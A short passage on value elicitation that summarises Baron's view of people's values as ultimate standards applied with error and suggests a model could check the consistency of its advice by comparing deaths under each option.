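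Baron thinks people have real values, in the form of ultimate standards, but often lack the information to apply them, so each answer is an approximation with some error. Advocates of one survey method claim that respondents remove their own inconsistencies when asked to think about them. A model could do something similar before it gives advice, by stating how many people would die under each option and checking whether saving the higher share brings any benefit that this count leaves out.
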